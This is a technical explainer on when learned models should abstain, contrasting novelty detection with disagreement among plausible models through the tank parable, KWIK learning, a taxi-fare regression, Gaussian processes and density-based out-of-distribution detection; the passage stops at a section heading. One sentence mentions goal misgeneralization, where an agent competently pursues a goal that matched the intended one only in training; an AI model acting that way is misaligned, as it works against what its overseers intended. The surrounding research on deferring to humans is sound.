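# Novelty detection and disagreement among plausible models: two signals for when a learned system should not be trusted

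## Novelty and disagreement: two reasons to distrust a prediction

A learned model returns an answer for every input, including inputs on which it has little chance of being right. Machine learning researchers have two main ways of spotting such inputs. Novelty detection measures how far an input lies from the training data. Disagreement detection checks whether several models that fit the training data about equally well give different answers on the input. A system can use either signal to decide when to withhold its prediction and pass the case to a person. This is especially useful in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, where a wrong answer does far more harm than a delay. The two signals often occur together, but not always, so a system that relies on only one of them will flag some predictions that are correct and miss some serious mistakes.

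A story about tanks shows the difference. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts a story in which the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. When they went back to the photographs, they found that every Soviet tank was in sunshine and every American tank was under cloud, and that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness.

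This story is a parable and probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions dating back to 1992, finds no primary source and traces the likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s. The details also vary between versions. The one Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told in 1992, which Taylor and colleagues cite, compares woods with tanks to woods without them and has no Soviets. The Dreyfuses themselves called it a legend. The story is still a useful example because the flaw it describes is easy to state exactly.

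One rule could label the photographs by tank type and another by brightness. The two rules agree on every training photograph, so checking them against those photographs can't favour either. They disagree on a US tank in sunshine, which the tank-type rule labels American and the brightness rule labels Soviet. The training set had many sunny pictures and many US tanks, but no US tanks in sunshine.

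A single trained network learns one of these rules, most likely the simpler one, and its output gives no indication of the other. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that can detect that its training set lacks Soviet tanks on cloudy days and query the user about them. The problem, which they call inductive ambiguity identification, is to find the inputs whose labels the training data leave underdetermined and to ask a person only when necessary. Agents can have the same problem, called goal misgeneralization, when they competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

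### Two questions about an input

A few definitions make the tank case precise. A hypothesis class, written H, is the set of all rules that a learning algorithm may choose from. Each rule, or hypothesis, h takes an input x and gives an output h(x). Once the algorithm has N labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), some hypotheses have got at least one of them wrong. The rest form the version space:

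V = {h ∈ H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to N}

The region of disagreement is the set of inputs on which at least two members of V give different outputs. If tank type and brightness are the only two hypotheses, it contains sunny photos of US tanks and cloudy photos of Soviet ones. Abstaining means giving no label, written as ⊥ in the literature. Real labels contain errors, and a useful model rarely fits all of them, so in practice researchers replace the version space with a looser set of plausible models, which fit the training data about as well as any other model under consideration.

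Disagreement of this sort is only one part of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds with a pair of examples. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land, however many tosses they have watched. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means that it comes from randomness in the outcome and more data would not remove it. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because it comes from missing knowledge. Disagreement within a version space is entirely epistemic. If a photograph is too murky to show which tank is in it, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and every plausible model might agree on fifty-fifty odds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the boundary between the two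 kinds depends on how the input is described. If an infrared image is added to the murky photograph, a model may be able to learn to tell the tanks apart.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, but this need not be visible in the input itself. If the training photographs all came from one camera, a photograph from a new camera can be OOD and still look ordinary, while a very unusual one from the original camera is still in-distribution. Detectors therefore rely on a proxy, usually the input's distance from the training examples or the density of training examples around it. For neural networks, the distance is often measured in feature space, the internal representation that the network computes before its output layer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that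 being far away in feature space is not the same as being OOD, so detectors that rely on this distance will misclassify some inputs however they are tuned.

So there are two questions to put about any input:

- Is this input far from the training data?
- Do the models that the training data leave standing differ on this input?

How far an input is from the training data depends on how we measure distance. If we compare photos pixel by pixel, a photo of a US tank in sunshine is close to the photos of Soviet tanks in sunshine, because most of the picture is sky and trees. If we reduce each photo to two numbers, tank type and brightness, the same photo is far from both training groups.

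Whether plausible models disagree about a new point depends on the hypothesis class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with hypotheses that are rectangles in the plane, each labelling the points inside it positive and the points outside negative. If the rectangles must be parallel to the axes, a few labelled points can fix the label of a new point, because every rectangle that fits them gives the new point the same label. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, there are more ways to fit the same data, and some of the rectangles that fit include the new point while others exclude it.

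The older literature on abstention, which goes back at least to 1970, makes a similar but slightly different distinction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and divides the reasons for abstaining into novelty rejection, for examples too unlike the training set, and ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and output. It attributes ambiguity to two causes that more data will not fix: outcomes that vary at random, and a true rule that lies outside the hypothesis class. Neither cause applies to the sunny US tank, because its label is not random, the right rule is in the class, and one more labelled photograph would resolve the ambiguity. Novelty rejection doesn't help much either if the picture looks ordinary, so disagreement among plausible models is the signal suited to this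 case.

Hendrickx and colleagues also note a practical difference, which is that a novelty rejector can work as a separate filter in front of a model, using no information from the model. This makes it easy to add to an existing system, but the filter may then have no information about which properties of the input the labels depend on. The difficulty in the tank story is knowing which properties those are.

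### Four combinations

An input can be novel or familiar, and the plausible models can agree or disagree on it. All four combinations occur. In the table, distance depends roughly on how the pictures look.

| | Plausible models agree | Plausible models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Another Soviet tank in ordinary sunshine | A US tank in ordinary sunshine |
| **Novel** | A Soviet tank in the desert at noon, brighter than any training picture | A lion, for a classifier with only house cats and dogs in its training set |

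The lion example is adapted from MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk by Jessica Taylor. People know that wild cats are cats, but training pictures of house cats and dogs may not contain that information. "Cat" and "small domestic cat" both fit those pictures but classify a lion differently, and a lion is unlike anything in the training set, so it would trigger both the disagreement and novelty signals.

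The choice of signal matters when an input is novel or ambiguous but not both. A novelty detector flags the desert tank, but the input is unambiguous because tank type and brightness both give the label "Soviet", so asking a human to check it wastes their time. A detector that compares pixels does not flag the sunny US tank, and a network that sorts by brightness mislabels it.

Some new combinations of familiar parts are unambiguous. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) give an example in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. Their system translates questions into database queries, and it assumes that each word contributes its own pieces to the query and that the query is the sum of these pieces. The training set contains "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", but not "area of Ohio". The missing translation equals the one for "cities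 in Ohio", minus the one for "cities in Iowa", plus the one for "area of Iowa". Every mapping that fits the three examples therefore gives the same translation for the fourth.

Pairing cities or area with Iowa or Ohio gives four combinations, and the training set covers three of them. The tank training set covers only two of its four combinations. In those two, tank type and weather always change together, so there is no way to separate their effects using that data.

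Khani and colleagues built a complete system on this principle, which they call unanimity. The system gives an output only if all consistent mappings produce it, and otherwise answers "don't know". On GeoQuery, a standard set of questions about US geography, all of its answers were correct, even though real questions violate the assumption that a question's meaning is the sum of its words' meanings. However, it recovered only 70% of the individual predicates and 59% of the full queries, and abstained on the rest.

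### Learning that predicts only on agreement

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives the general theory of such learners, known as the KWIK framework after the paper's title. The learner starts with a hypothesis class H and the assumption, called realizability, that H contains the true rule h\*. Inputs arrive one at a time. For each, the learner either outputs a prediction, which must lie within a tolerance ε of the truth, or abstains by outputting ⊥ and receives the correct label (or a noisy observation of it). A single bad prediction makes the entire run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen δ. The number of abstentions must also stay under some bound, because otherwise a learner could meet the other conditions by never predicting.

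KWIK allows an adversary to choose the inputs, whereas most guarantees in learning theory hold only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Under KWIK, the inputs can shift by any amount, and their novelty alone does no harm as long as the rule that labels them stays the same and belongs to H.

The enumeration algorithm is a very simple KWIK learner for a finite class H with noise-free labels. It keeps a version space V, which starts as all of H. When an input x arrives, it computes h(x) for every h in V. If the outputs are all the same, it predicts that output. If they differ, it outputs ⊥, receives the label y, and deletes every hypothesis with h(x) ≠ y.

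If V initially contains only the two rules from the parable, sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy US tanks leave it unchanged, because both rules give them the same labels. The rules disagree on a sunny US tank, so the algorithm outputs ⊥, a person supplies the label "US", and the algorithm removes the brightness rule from V. It never abstains again, and it labels a cloudy Soviet tank correctly without having seen an example of one.

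Two rules is a suspiciously short list, though. Suppose instead that H contains every rule that depends only on whether the tank is Soviet and whether the picture is bright. There are four kinds of photograph, each of which can get either label, and so 2⁴ = 16 rules. The first sunny Soviet tank splits them eight against eight and forces an abstention, and so does the first cloudy US tank. Four rules remain:

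- tank type alone
- brightness alone
- "Soviet" only if the tank is Soviet and the picture bright
- "Soviet" if either holds

The algorithm abstains a third time on a sunny US tank, and the label leaves only the first and third rules on the list. It abstains a fourth time on a cloudy Soviet tank, and that label leaves only the rule based on tank type. The algorithm has made no mistakes, but it has needed a label for every kind of photograph. When no rule is excluded in advance, examples of one kind carry no information about another.

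The algorithm abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It outputs ⊥ only when at least two members of V differ on x, so the label then removes at least one of them. V starts with |H| members and always keeps the true rule, which never produces a wrong label, so at most |H| − 1 members can be removed. The algorithm also makes no mistakes, because it predicts only when all members of V agree, and the true rule is among them. For the two-rule class the bound is 1, and the algorithm abstains once. For the sixteen-rule class the bound is 15, but the algorithm abstains only 4 times because each label happens to remove half of the remaining rules.

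A well-chosen hypothesis class can greatly reduce the number of times a learner must abstain. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar with n regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With 20 regulars there are over a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so 379 abstentions are enough in the worst case.

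Other classes can require an impractical number of abstentions if the learner may never be wrong. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) discusses the class in which each hypothesis labels exactly one string of n bits "yes" and all others "no". Avoiding every mistake on this class can require 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions, which is 1,048,575 for 20 bits. A learner allowed one mistake can answer "no" until it reaches the exception, without ever abstaining. More generally, allowing k mistakes reduces the bound on abstentions for a finite class to (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a class as large as the 20-bit one and one allowed mistake, the bound is 2,048. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) defines a quantity that gives, for any class and any number of allowed mistakes, the smallest worst-case total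 of mistakes and abstentions that a deterministic learner can achieve.

Noise slows learning because one contrary label no longer proves a hypothesis wrong. To estimate the bias of a coin, a KWIK learner has to abstain for (1/2ε²)·ln(2/δ) tosses. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, that is 185 tosses, compared with a single observation if the bias were reported without noise. The coin is also an example of ambiguity without novelty, because after the first toss it is familiar but the plausible values of its bias still differ.

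### Two limits

The guarantee of no mistakes depends on realizability and can fail badly without it. Suppose the army's labels record who operates the tank, and the Soviets have captured a few American ones. The class still contains only the tank-type and brightness rules. Both rules label a captured tank under cloud "US", so the learner outputs "US" and is wrong. It receives labels only when it abstains, so nothing corrects it. A captured tank in sunshine is worse, because the rules disagree and the learner abstains, receives the label "Soviet", and deletes the tank-type rule. Only the brightness rule remains, so the learner never abstains again and labels every sunny American tank "Soviet".

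If the labels eliminate every hypothesis, the version space is empty, and Li, Littman and Walsh note that this proves the true rule was never in the class. But the captured tanks example shows that a run can end before every hypothesis is eliminated, so the problem can go unnoticed.

New kinds of object break the assumption in a cruder way. Li, Lu and colleagues describe a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one or the other. A set of such classifiers could all agree on the label, since none of them has "airplane" among its outputs. This is the best argument for keeping a novelty detector even where one can compute disagreement exactly, because the airplane looks nothing like a cat or a dog and a sensible distance measure would show it.

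Learning has proved harder without realizability. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allow the best hypothesis in the class to be somewhat wrong, and find that learning can become substantially slower even on simple problems. Taylor and colleagues say that the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. Zhang and Chaudhuri tried a milder assumption, that the labels differ from some hypothesis in H on at most l examples. They proved that for some finite classes, any learner that abstains only finitely often must make at least l mistakes.

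The other limit is computation. The enumeration algorithm has to store and evaluate every surviving hypothesis, and most interesting classes have exponentially or infinitely many. The number of abstentions can also grow exponentially. For rules of the form "yes if all of these conditions hold", with the conditions drawn from n yes-or-no variables, a learner that may guess needs to make at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues cited efficient KWIK algorithms only for small finite classes and low-dimensional linear ones, and listed neural networks as a direction for future research. People who work with neural networks usually use a sample of plausible models instead, such as a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starts.

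Linear rules avoid the computational problem because the learner never has to list them. If the output is a weighted sum of d input variables and there is no noise, the learner only has to check whether the new input is a linear combination of inputs with known outputs. If it is, every set of weights that fits the data gives the same answer. If it isn't, the learner abstains and receives the label. Each of these inputs is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so the learner abstains at most d times. Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a traveller who learns the costs of roads, each described by three numbers. If a road described by [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one described by [1, 0, 0] costs 1, then a road described by [0, 1, 1] must cost 2, even though nobody has taken it. The cost of a road described by [0, 0, 1] could still be anything.

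## A fitted line: when distance and disagreement coincide and when they part

Linear rules are simple enough to work out both signals by hand. Suppose a taxi company charges one rate per kilometre and another per hour of waiting. A ride is a pair of numbers x = (x₁, x₂), its length in kilometres and its waiting time in hours, and the fare is

y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The training set has two rides, (1, 0), which cost 3, and (2, 0), which cost 6. Either ride is enough to fix w₁ at 3, but w₂ is undetermined because neither ride included any waiting. The version space is every rule with weights w = (3, b), where b can be any number.

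A new ride of 100 km with no waiting, (100, 0), costs 300 under every rule in the version space. A new ride of 1.5 km with half an hour of waiting, (1.5, 0.5), costs 4.5 + 0.5b, which could be anything. A single label for the second ride would determine b. If that ride cost 5.5, b would be 2, and the price of every other ride would be determined too.

Distance ranks the two rides in the opposite order. The long ride is 98 units from the nearest training ride, and the short one is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 units from both training rides. A detector that scores inputs by distance to the nearest training ride therefore gives the long ride a novelty score about 139 times as high. Any threshold low enough to flag the short ride also flags the long one, which is novel but unambiguous.

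The distances also depend on the units. If the company recorded waiting time in seconds, the short ride would be 1,800 units from the training data, farther than the long one. The disagreement would stay the same, because the unknown rate b would shrink by the same factor as the waiting time grew. A common remedy is to divide each variable by its spread in the training data, but that is impossible here because the waiting time has zero spread.

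### Adding noise and a prior

The version space gives an infinite range for the short ride and no range at all for the long one, which is too crude for real data. The usual Bayesian treatment assigns every rule a probability instead. It assumes that each label equals the true output plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and that before any data arrive the weights follow a Gaussian prior, w ~ N(0, τ²I), with mean zero and variance τ² for each weight. Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels as a vector y. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of w given the data is proportional to

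exp(−|y − Xw|² / 2σ²) · exp(−|w|² / 2τ²)

The exponent is quadratic in w, so the result is again Gaussian. The quadratic terms add up to −½wᵀAw, where A = XᵀX/σ² + I/τ², and this makes A⁻¹ the covariance matrix of the weights. The predicted output at x is xᵀw, a fixed combination of the weights, so its variance is

xᵀA⁻¹x = xᵀ(XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹x

*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes, gives the full derivation. The variance measures how far the plausible rules' predictions spread around their average, and does not include the noise in any new label.

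For the taxi data, XᵀX has 1² + 2² = 5 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. With σ = 0.01 and τ = 10, A is diagonal with entries 50,000.01 and 0.01. The two variances are

- at (100, 0): 100²/50,000.01 ≈ 0.2
- at (1.5, 0.5): 1.5²/50,000.01 + 0.5²/0.01 ≈ 25

Their square roots are 0.45 and 5, so the model predicts a price of 300 ± 0.45 for the long ride and 4.5 ± 5 for the short one, which matches the earlier conclusion.

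Both standard deviations depend on the values chosen for τ and σ. The 5 for the short ride is half of τ, so it comes entirely from the prior. With τ = 1 it would be 0.5, hardly more than for the long ride. The 0.45 for the long ride comes from the noise, which leaves the rate per kilometre uncertain by about σ/√5. A ride of 100 km multiplies that error by 100. If σ rises to 1, the standard deviation for the long ride rises to 45, while the one for the short ride barely changes. The long ride has the larger standard deviation once σ passes about 0.11, which is under 4% of the smaller label, so the long ride is safe only if the labels are very precise.

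The formula is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a mean with each direction scaled by how much the data vary along it. For a mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Here A replaces Σ, and the origin replaces μ because every rule gives a fare of zero for a ride with no length and no waiting. (If there were also an unknown starting fee, the distance would be measured from the mean of the training rides, and the standard deviation for the long ride would be 1.4.) Disagreement among linear rules is therefore a distance, but one that weights an hour of waiting about 2,200 times as heavily as a kilometre. A ride without waiting would have to be about 1,118 km long for its fare to be as uncertain as the short ride's. Some novelty detectors compute a Mahalanobis distance of this kind on a neural network's features.

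### Allowing any function that does not change too fast

The agreement about the long ride depends on the assumption that fares are linear. A real company might charge a flat price for a trip to the next city, and no number of one- and two-kilometre rides would reveal it. Someone who doubts linearity might assume only that fares don't change too abruptly. One way to state this assumption is that the fare function is L-Lipschitz. A function f is L-Lipschitz if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Its graph can curve, but the slope between any two points must stay between −L and L.

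Suppose f is L-Lipschitz and fits the training data without noise. If training input i has label yᵢ and lies at distance dᵢ from x, then f(x) must be between yᵢ − Ldᵢ and yᵢ + Ldᵢ. This holds for every training input, so

maxᵢ (yᵢ − Ldᵢ) ≤ f(x) ≤ minᵢ (yᵢ + Ldᵢ)

No tighter bounds are possible. The upper bound is an L-Lipschitz function of x, because the minimum of several L-Lipschitz functions is also L-Lipschitz. It passes through every training point, provided that no two labels differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. The same is true of the lower bound, and weighted averages of the two reach every value in between. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) derives the existence of such functions from McShane's extension theorem. LipFit, the software package described in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity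 constraints on GPU* (2026), fits scattered data by predicting the midpoint between the bounds. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives the same midpoint as the best reconstruction when only the function's Lipschitz constant is known. The midpoint's largest possible error at x is half the distance between the bounds.

The distance from x to the nearest training input, a measure of novelty, limits how much the plausible functions can disagree at x. If that input is at distance d and has label y, every plausible function's value at x lies between y − Ld and y + Ld, so any two differ by at most 2Ld. If all the training labels are equal, the nearest input sets both bounds and the range is exactly 2Ld. Disagreement within this class is then proportional to nearest-neighbour distance.

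The table compares the measures on the two taxi rides, with L = 10.

| | 100 km, no waiting | 1.5 km, half an hour of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training ride | 98 | 0.71 |
| Range over linear rules that are 10-Lipschitz | 0 | 9.5 |
| Range over all 10-Lipschitz functions | 1,960 | 11.1 |
| Standard deviation over linear rules, σ = 0.01, τ = 10 | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation over linear rules, σ = 1, τ = 10 | 45 | 5.0 |

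Without the assumption of linearity, the range of possible fares for the short ride widens only slightly, from 9.5 to 11.1, but the fare for the long ride can be anything from −974 to 986. Setting a distance threshold in effect treats all of these functions as plausible. That is sensible if nothing is known about how fares work, but very wasteful if a price list on the taxi's door gives a rate per kilometre.

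Even in this class, distance can overstate the disagreement, because it doesn't depend on the labels. The two training fares differ by 3 over a distance of 1, so L must be at least 3. If L is exactly 3, the fare has to rise at the maximum rate from the first ride to the second. A ride of 1.5 km without waiting must then cost exactly 4.5, even though it is 0.5 units from the nearest training ride.

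### Labels and the variance of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, specified by a kernel k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The kernel is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′ before any data arrive, and the average value is usually set to zero. The Bayesian linear model is a Gaussian process with kernel τ²x·x′, as *Regression* shows. Another common choice is the squared exponential or RBF kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2ℓ²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and falls towards 0 over a distance of a few length scales ℓ. Gaussian processes therefore cover both the strict class of linear rules and a permissive class in which an observation affects predictions only at nearby inputs.

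Their uncertainty has a surprising property. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, derive it by treating prediction as a problem of approximation. Try to approximate the unknown value f(x) by a weighted sum of the values at the training inputs, with weights a. If K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and k the vector of kernel values between x and each of them, the expected squared error is

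k(x, x) − 2aᵀk + aᵀKa

This is smallest for a = K⁻¹k, and the error that remains is

k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

The remaining error is uncorrelated with the training values. For Gaussian variables, this means it is also independent of them. Its variance therefore does not depend on the labels, which do not appear in the formula. Noise in the labels only adds σ² to the diagonal of K.

Suppose the two-kilometre ride had cost 50 instead of 6. No rate per kilometre fits both rides. The best compromise is 20.6, which misses the two fares by 17.6 and 8.8, although the model assumes noise of about 0.01. The predicted fare for the 100 km ride is now 2,060, but its standard deviation is still 0.45. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that the variance can be calculated without the labels because the calculation assumes that the model is right. Since it usually isn't in practice, they recommend using the labels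 to choose the kernel, for example by maximum likelihood or cross-validation.

They also prove that this variance is a form of disagreement. Every kernel comes with a class of functions and a norm, which is larger for rougher functions. The standard deviation s(x) of the Gaussian process equals the largest error that interpolation can make at x for any function with norm at most 1. Labels can be added to this picture. Let f̂ be the smoothest function that fits the labels, and let R be the largest norm a plausible function may have. Every other function that fits is f̂ plus a function that is zero at all the training inputs, and the squared norms of the two parts add up. The plausible values at x are therefore

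f̂(x) ± s(x)·√(R² − |f̂|²)

where |f̂| is the norm of f̂. The labels affect the square root, which is the same for all inputs. They can stretch or shrink the disagreement everywhere at once, but cannot change which inputs have more of it.

In *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014) call the absence of the labels from a Gaussian process's predictive variance "a somewhat disappointing feature". They propose a process with heavier tails, whose variance does depend on the labels, but again only through a single factor, (ν + β − 2)/(ν + n − 2). Here n is the number of training points, ν controls the tails, and β = yᵀK⁻¹y measures how surprising the labels are under the kernel. For the original taxi fares, an RBF kernel with ℓ = 1 and ν = 5, the factor is about 7.9, and it multiplies the variance of the long ride and the short ride alike.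 This helps set the overall size of the error bars, but a detector that ranks inputs by variance would still flag the same ones first.

So if a variable matters to the task, the kernel has to reflect it. Fitting the kernel to the labels can help when the training data vary in the right way. For instance, a kernel might have separate length scales for distance and waiting time, and a long one for waiting would mean that waiting hardly affects the fare. But the taxi data can't determine the length scale for waiting. Both training rides have zero waiting time, so that length scale drops out of every entry of K and has no effect on how well the model fits. It does affect the standard deviation at the short ride, which can be anything from 0.17 to 1.0 if the length scale for distance is 1. The tank photographs have a similar gap, since tank type and brightness never vary separately in them.

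### Bayesian neural networks far from the data

Large neural networks look like a permissive class because they can approximate almost any function. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one setting, and its disagreement score is the spread of outputs across sampled weights. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that nothing in Bayesian inference guarantees that this score rises far from the training data, although many researchers have assumed that it must.

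The first example is a class of just two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. If data from g arrive in one small region, they soon rule out h, leaving no uncertainty anywhere, however far an input is from that region. This is again an example of a version space. Real network architectures can represent many more functions, so the example leaves open how they behave.

Exact Bayesian inference is intractable for ordinary networks, so a poor result might be due to the approximation. D'Angelo and Henning avoid this problem by using the known result that an infinitely wide network with suitable random weights is a Gaussian process. Its kernel depends on the architecture, and for regression the variance formula above is exact.

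With an RBF kernel, disagreement and novelty coincide, as people expect. The first term of the variance, k(x, x), is the same everywhere, and the second subtracts a sum of similarities to the training inputs, much like an estimate of their density. The uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the data. But with the kernel of a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, the first term depends on the size of the input, as it does for the linear model, and the similarities do not track distance.

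D'Angelo and Henning tried both kinds of kernel on small two-dimensional problems. In one, 50 training points lay on two concentric rings, with nothing in the centre or in the gap between the rings. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in both empty regions, but the ReLU networks did not. Finite networks, sampled with a slow but accurate method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, behaved much like the infinite ones, so the result was not caused by assuming infinite width. The prior also affected uncertainty: the same network fitted the data well under two different priors over its weights, but gave very different uncertainties away from the data.

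In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, a shorter workshop version, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) explain why they measure disagreement and not the prediction's overall uncertainty. Overall uncertainty is also high for a murky photograph on which every network gives even odds, so a detector based on it would flag an ambiguous image as unfamiliar.

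D'Angelo and Henning also argue that generalizing well can make a model worse at detecting novel inputs. They fitted 35 noisy points from a sine wave with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029, though the margins of error overlap) and a clearly higher marginal likelihood, a standard score for choosing between models. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the data, because a few cycles of a periodic function determine the rest. The RBF kernel's uncertainty increased there.

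Whether this is a drawback depends on what the detector is for. If the wave continues, the distant predictions are correct and flagging them would be a false alarm, as it would be for the 100 km taxi ride. If the wave stops at the edge of the data, the periodic kernel makes confident but wrong predictions, and the RBF kernel gives a useful warning. Prior knowledge removes plausible models and the disagreement among them, which avoids false alarms when the knowledge is right but can hide errors when it is wrong.

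The results on images are less clear-cut than those in the plane. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to tell two handwritten digits apart, then tested whether their uncertainty could pick out pictures of clothing. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. The kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer scored 0.995, and the RBF kernel scored between 0.893 and 0.990, depending on its length scale. So the kernel that failed on the rings did slightly better here. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that pixel distance is a poor guide to similarity between images, since some OOD images are closer to the training set than some ordinary test images are. The ReLU kernel's high score also doesn't show that it detects OOD inputs reliably in general. When they searched slices through the space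 of images for the points of lowest uncertainty, the images they found barely resembled digits.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) is a novelty score for neural networks that uses no labels. A target network has random weights that never change, and a second network, the predictor, is trained to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs. The score for a new input is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The predictor should do well on inputs like the training data, so a large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

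This seems to have little to do with whether plausible models disagree about the task. Yet Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that for infinitely wide networks the score matches the variance across the networks of a deep ensemble. The reason is visible in the formula for a trained network of this kind. If f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training, then after training on inputs X with labels Y it computes

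f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(Y − f₀(X))

Here Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In the infinite-width limit, Θ is the same for every random initialization and stays fixed during training.

Take two members of the ensemble and subtract one from the other. The labels cancel. If δ is the difference between their starting functions, the difference between the trained networks is

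δ(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹δ(X)

The same subtraction works for RND. The predictor trains on the target's outputs instead of on labels, and subtracting the target from the trained predictor gives the same expression, with δ as the difference between the predictor's starting function and the target. If all the networks have the same architecture and draw their initial weights from the same distribution, the RND error therefore has the same distribution as the difference between two ensemble members, and half its average square equals the ensemble variance. Zanger and colleagues extend the result to a single RND network with K outputs, where half the average squared error has the same distribution as the variance measured across K + 1 ensemble members.

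The equivalence with Bayesian inference requires a different target from the random one used in ordinary RND. An ensemble's spread depends on two kernels, one describing the random starting functions and Θ describing the training, while a Bayesian posterior depends on only one. Zanger and colleagues build a target from the gradients of the predictor's starting network, chosen so that the error before training has covariance Θ. After training, the error is a random draw from the Bayesian posterior of the Gaussian process with kernel Θ, shifted to have mean zero.

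The proofs also assume full-batch gradient descent with infinitely small steps, run until it converges, and a fixed training set. The last assumption excludes the best-known use of RND, in which an agent explores an environment and its data change as it learns. To check the theory on finite networks, Zanger and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 10 points in three dimensions and compared an ensemble of 512 networks with one RND network with 512 outputs on 5,000 test points. The gap between the two scores shrank sharply as the networks got wider, which supports the theory, though only on a very small problem.

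In this limit, the ensemble's disagreement no longer depends on the labels, so the result is not evidence that RND detects ambiguity about the task. Ordinary networks fall outside the limit because they learn features, so the labels change the kernel during training. Zanger and colleagues leave open how far the equivalence holds in such networks. Labels also influence SNGP, a method that places an approximate Gaussian process on top of a network's features, through feature learning. Whether this makes its variance more useful depends on which differences between inputs the features preserve.

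## House numbers shown to a model of photographs: density and Mahalanobis distance

Density is another measure of novelty, besides distance to the nearest training example. A density model learns a function p(x) that is high where training inputs are common and low where they are rare. In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested that a system could refuse to classify any input whose density falls below a threshold. The idea became more attractive once neural networks could estimate densities for whole images.

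Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested density as a novelty signal in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using two sets of pictures that nobody would confuse. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and then computed densities for pictures from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Glow gave the house numbers higher densities than the photographs it was trained on.

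Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 training images averaged 3.386, new CIFAR-10 images 3.464, and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the gap of 1.075 between the new photographs and the house numbers comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A typical house number therefore has about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical new photograph, and any density threshold low enough to accept the photographs also accepts the house numbers.

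The whole distribution of house-number densities was shifted upwards, so the result did not come from a few odd pictures. The gap was there throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, had the same problem. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing did too, giving handwritten digits 1.833 bits per dimension and new clothing 2.958. However, a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

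### Less varied pictures get higher densities

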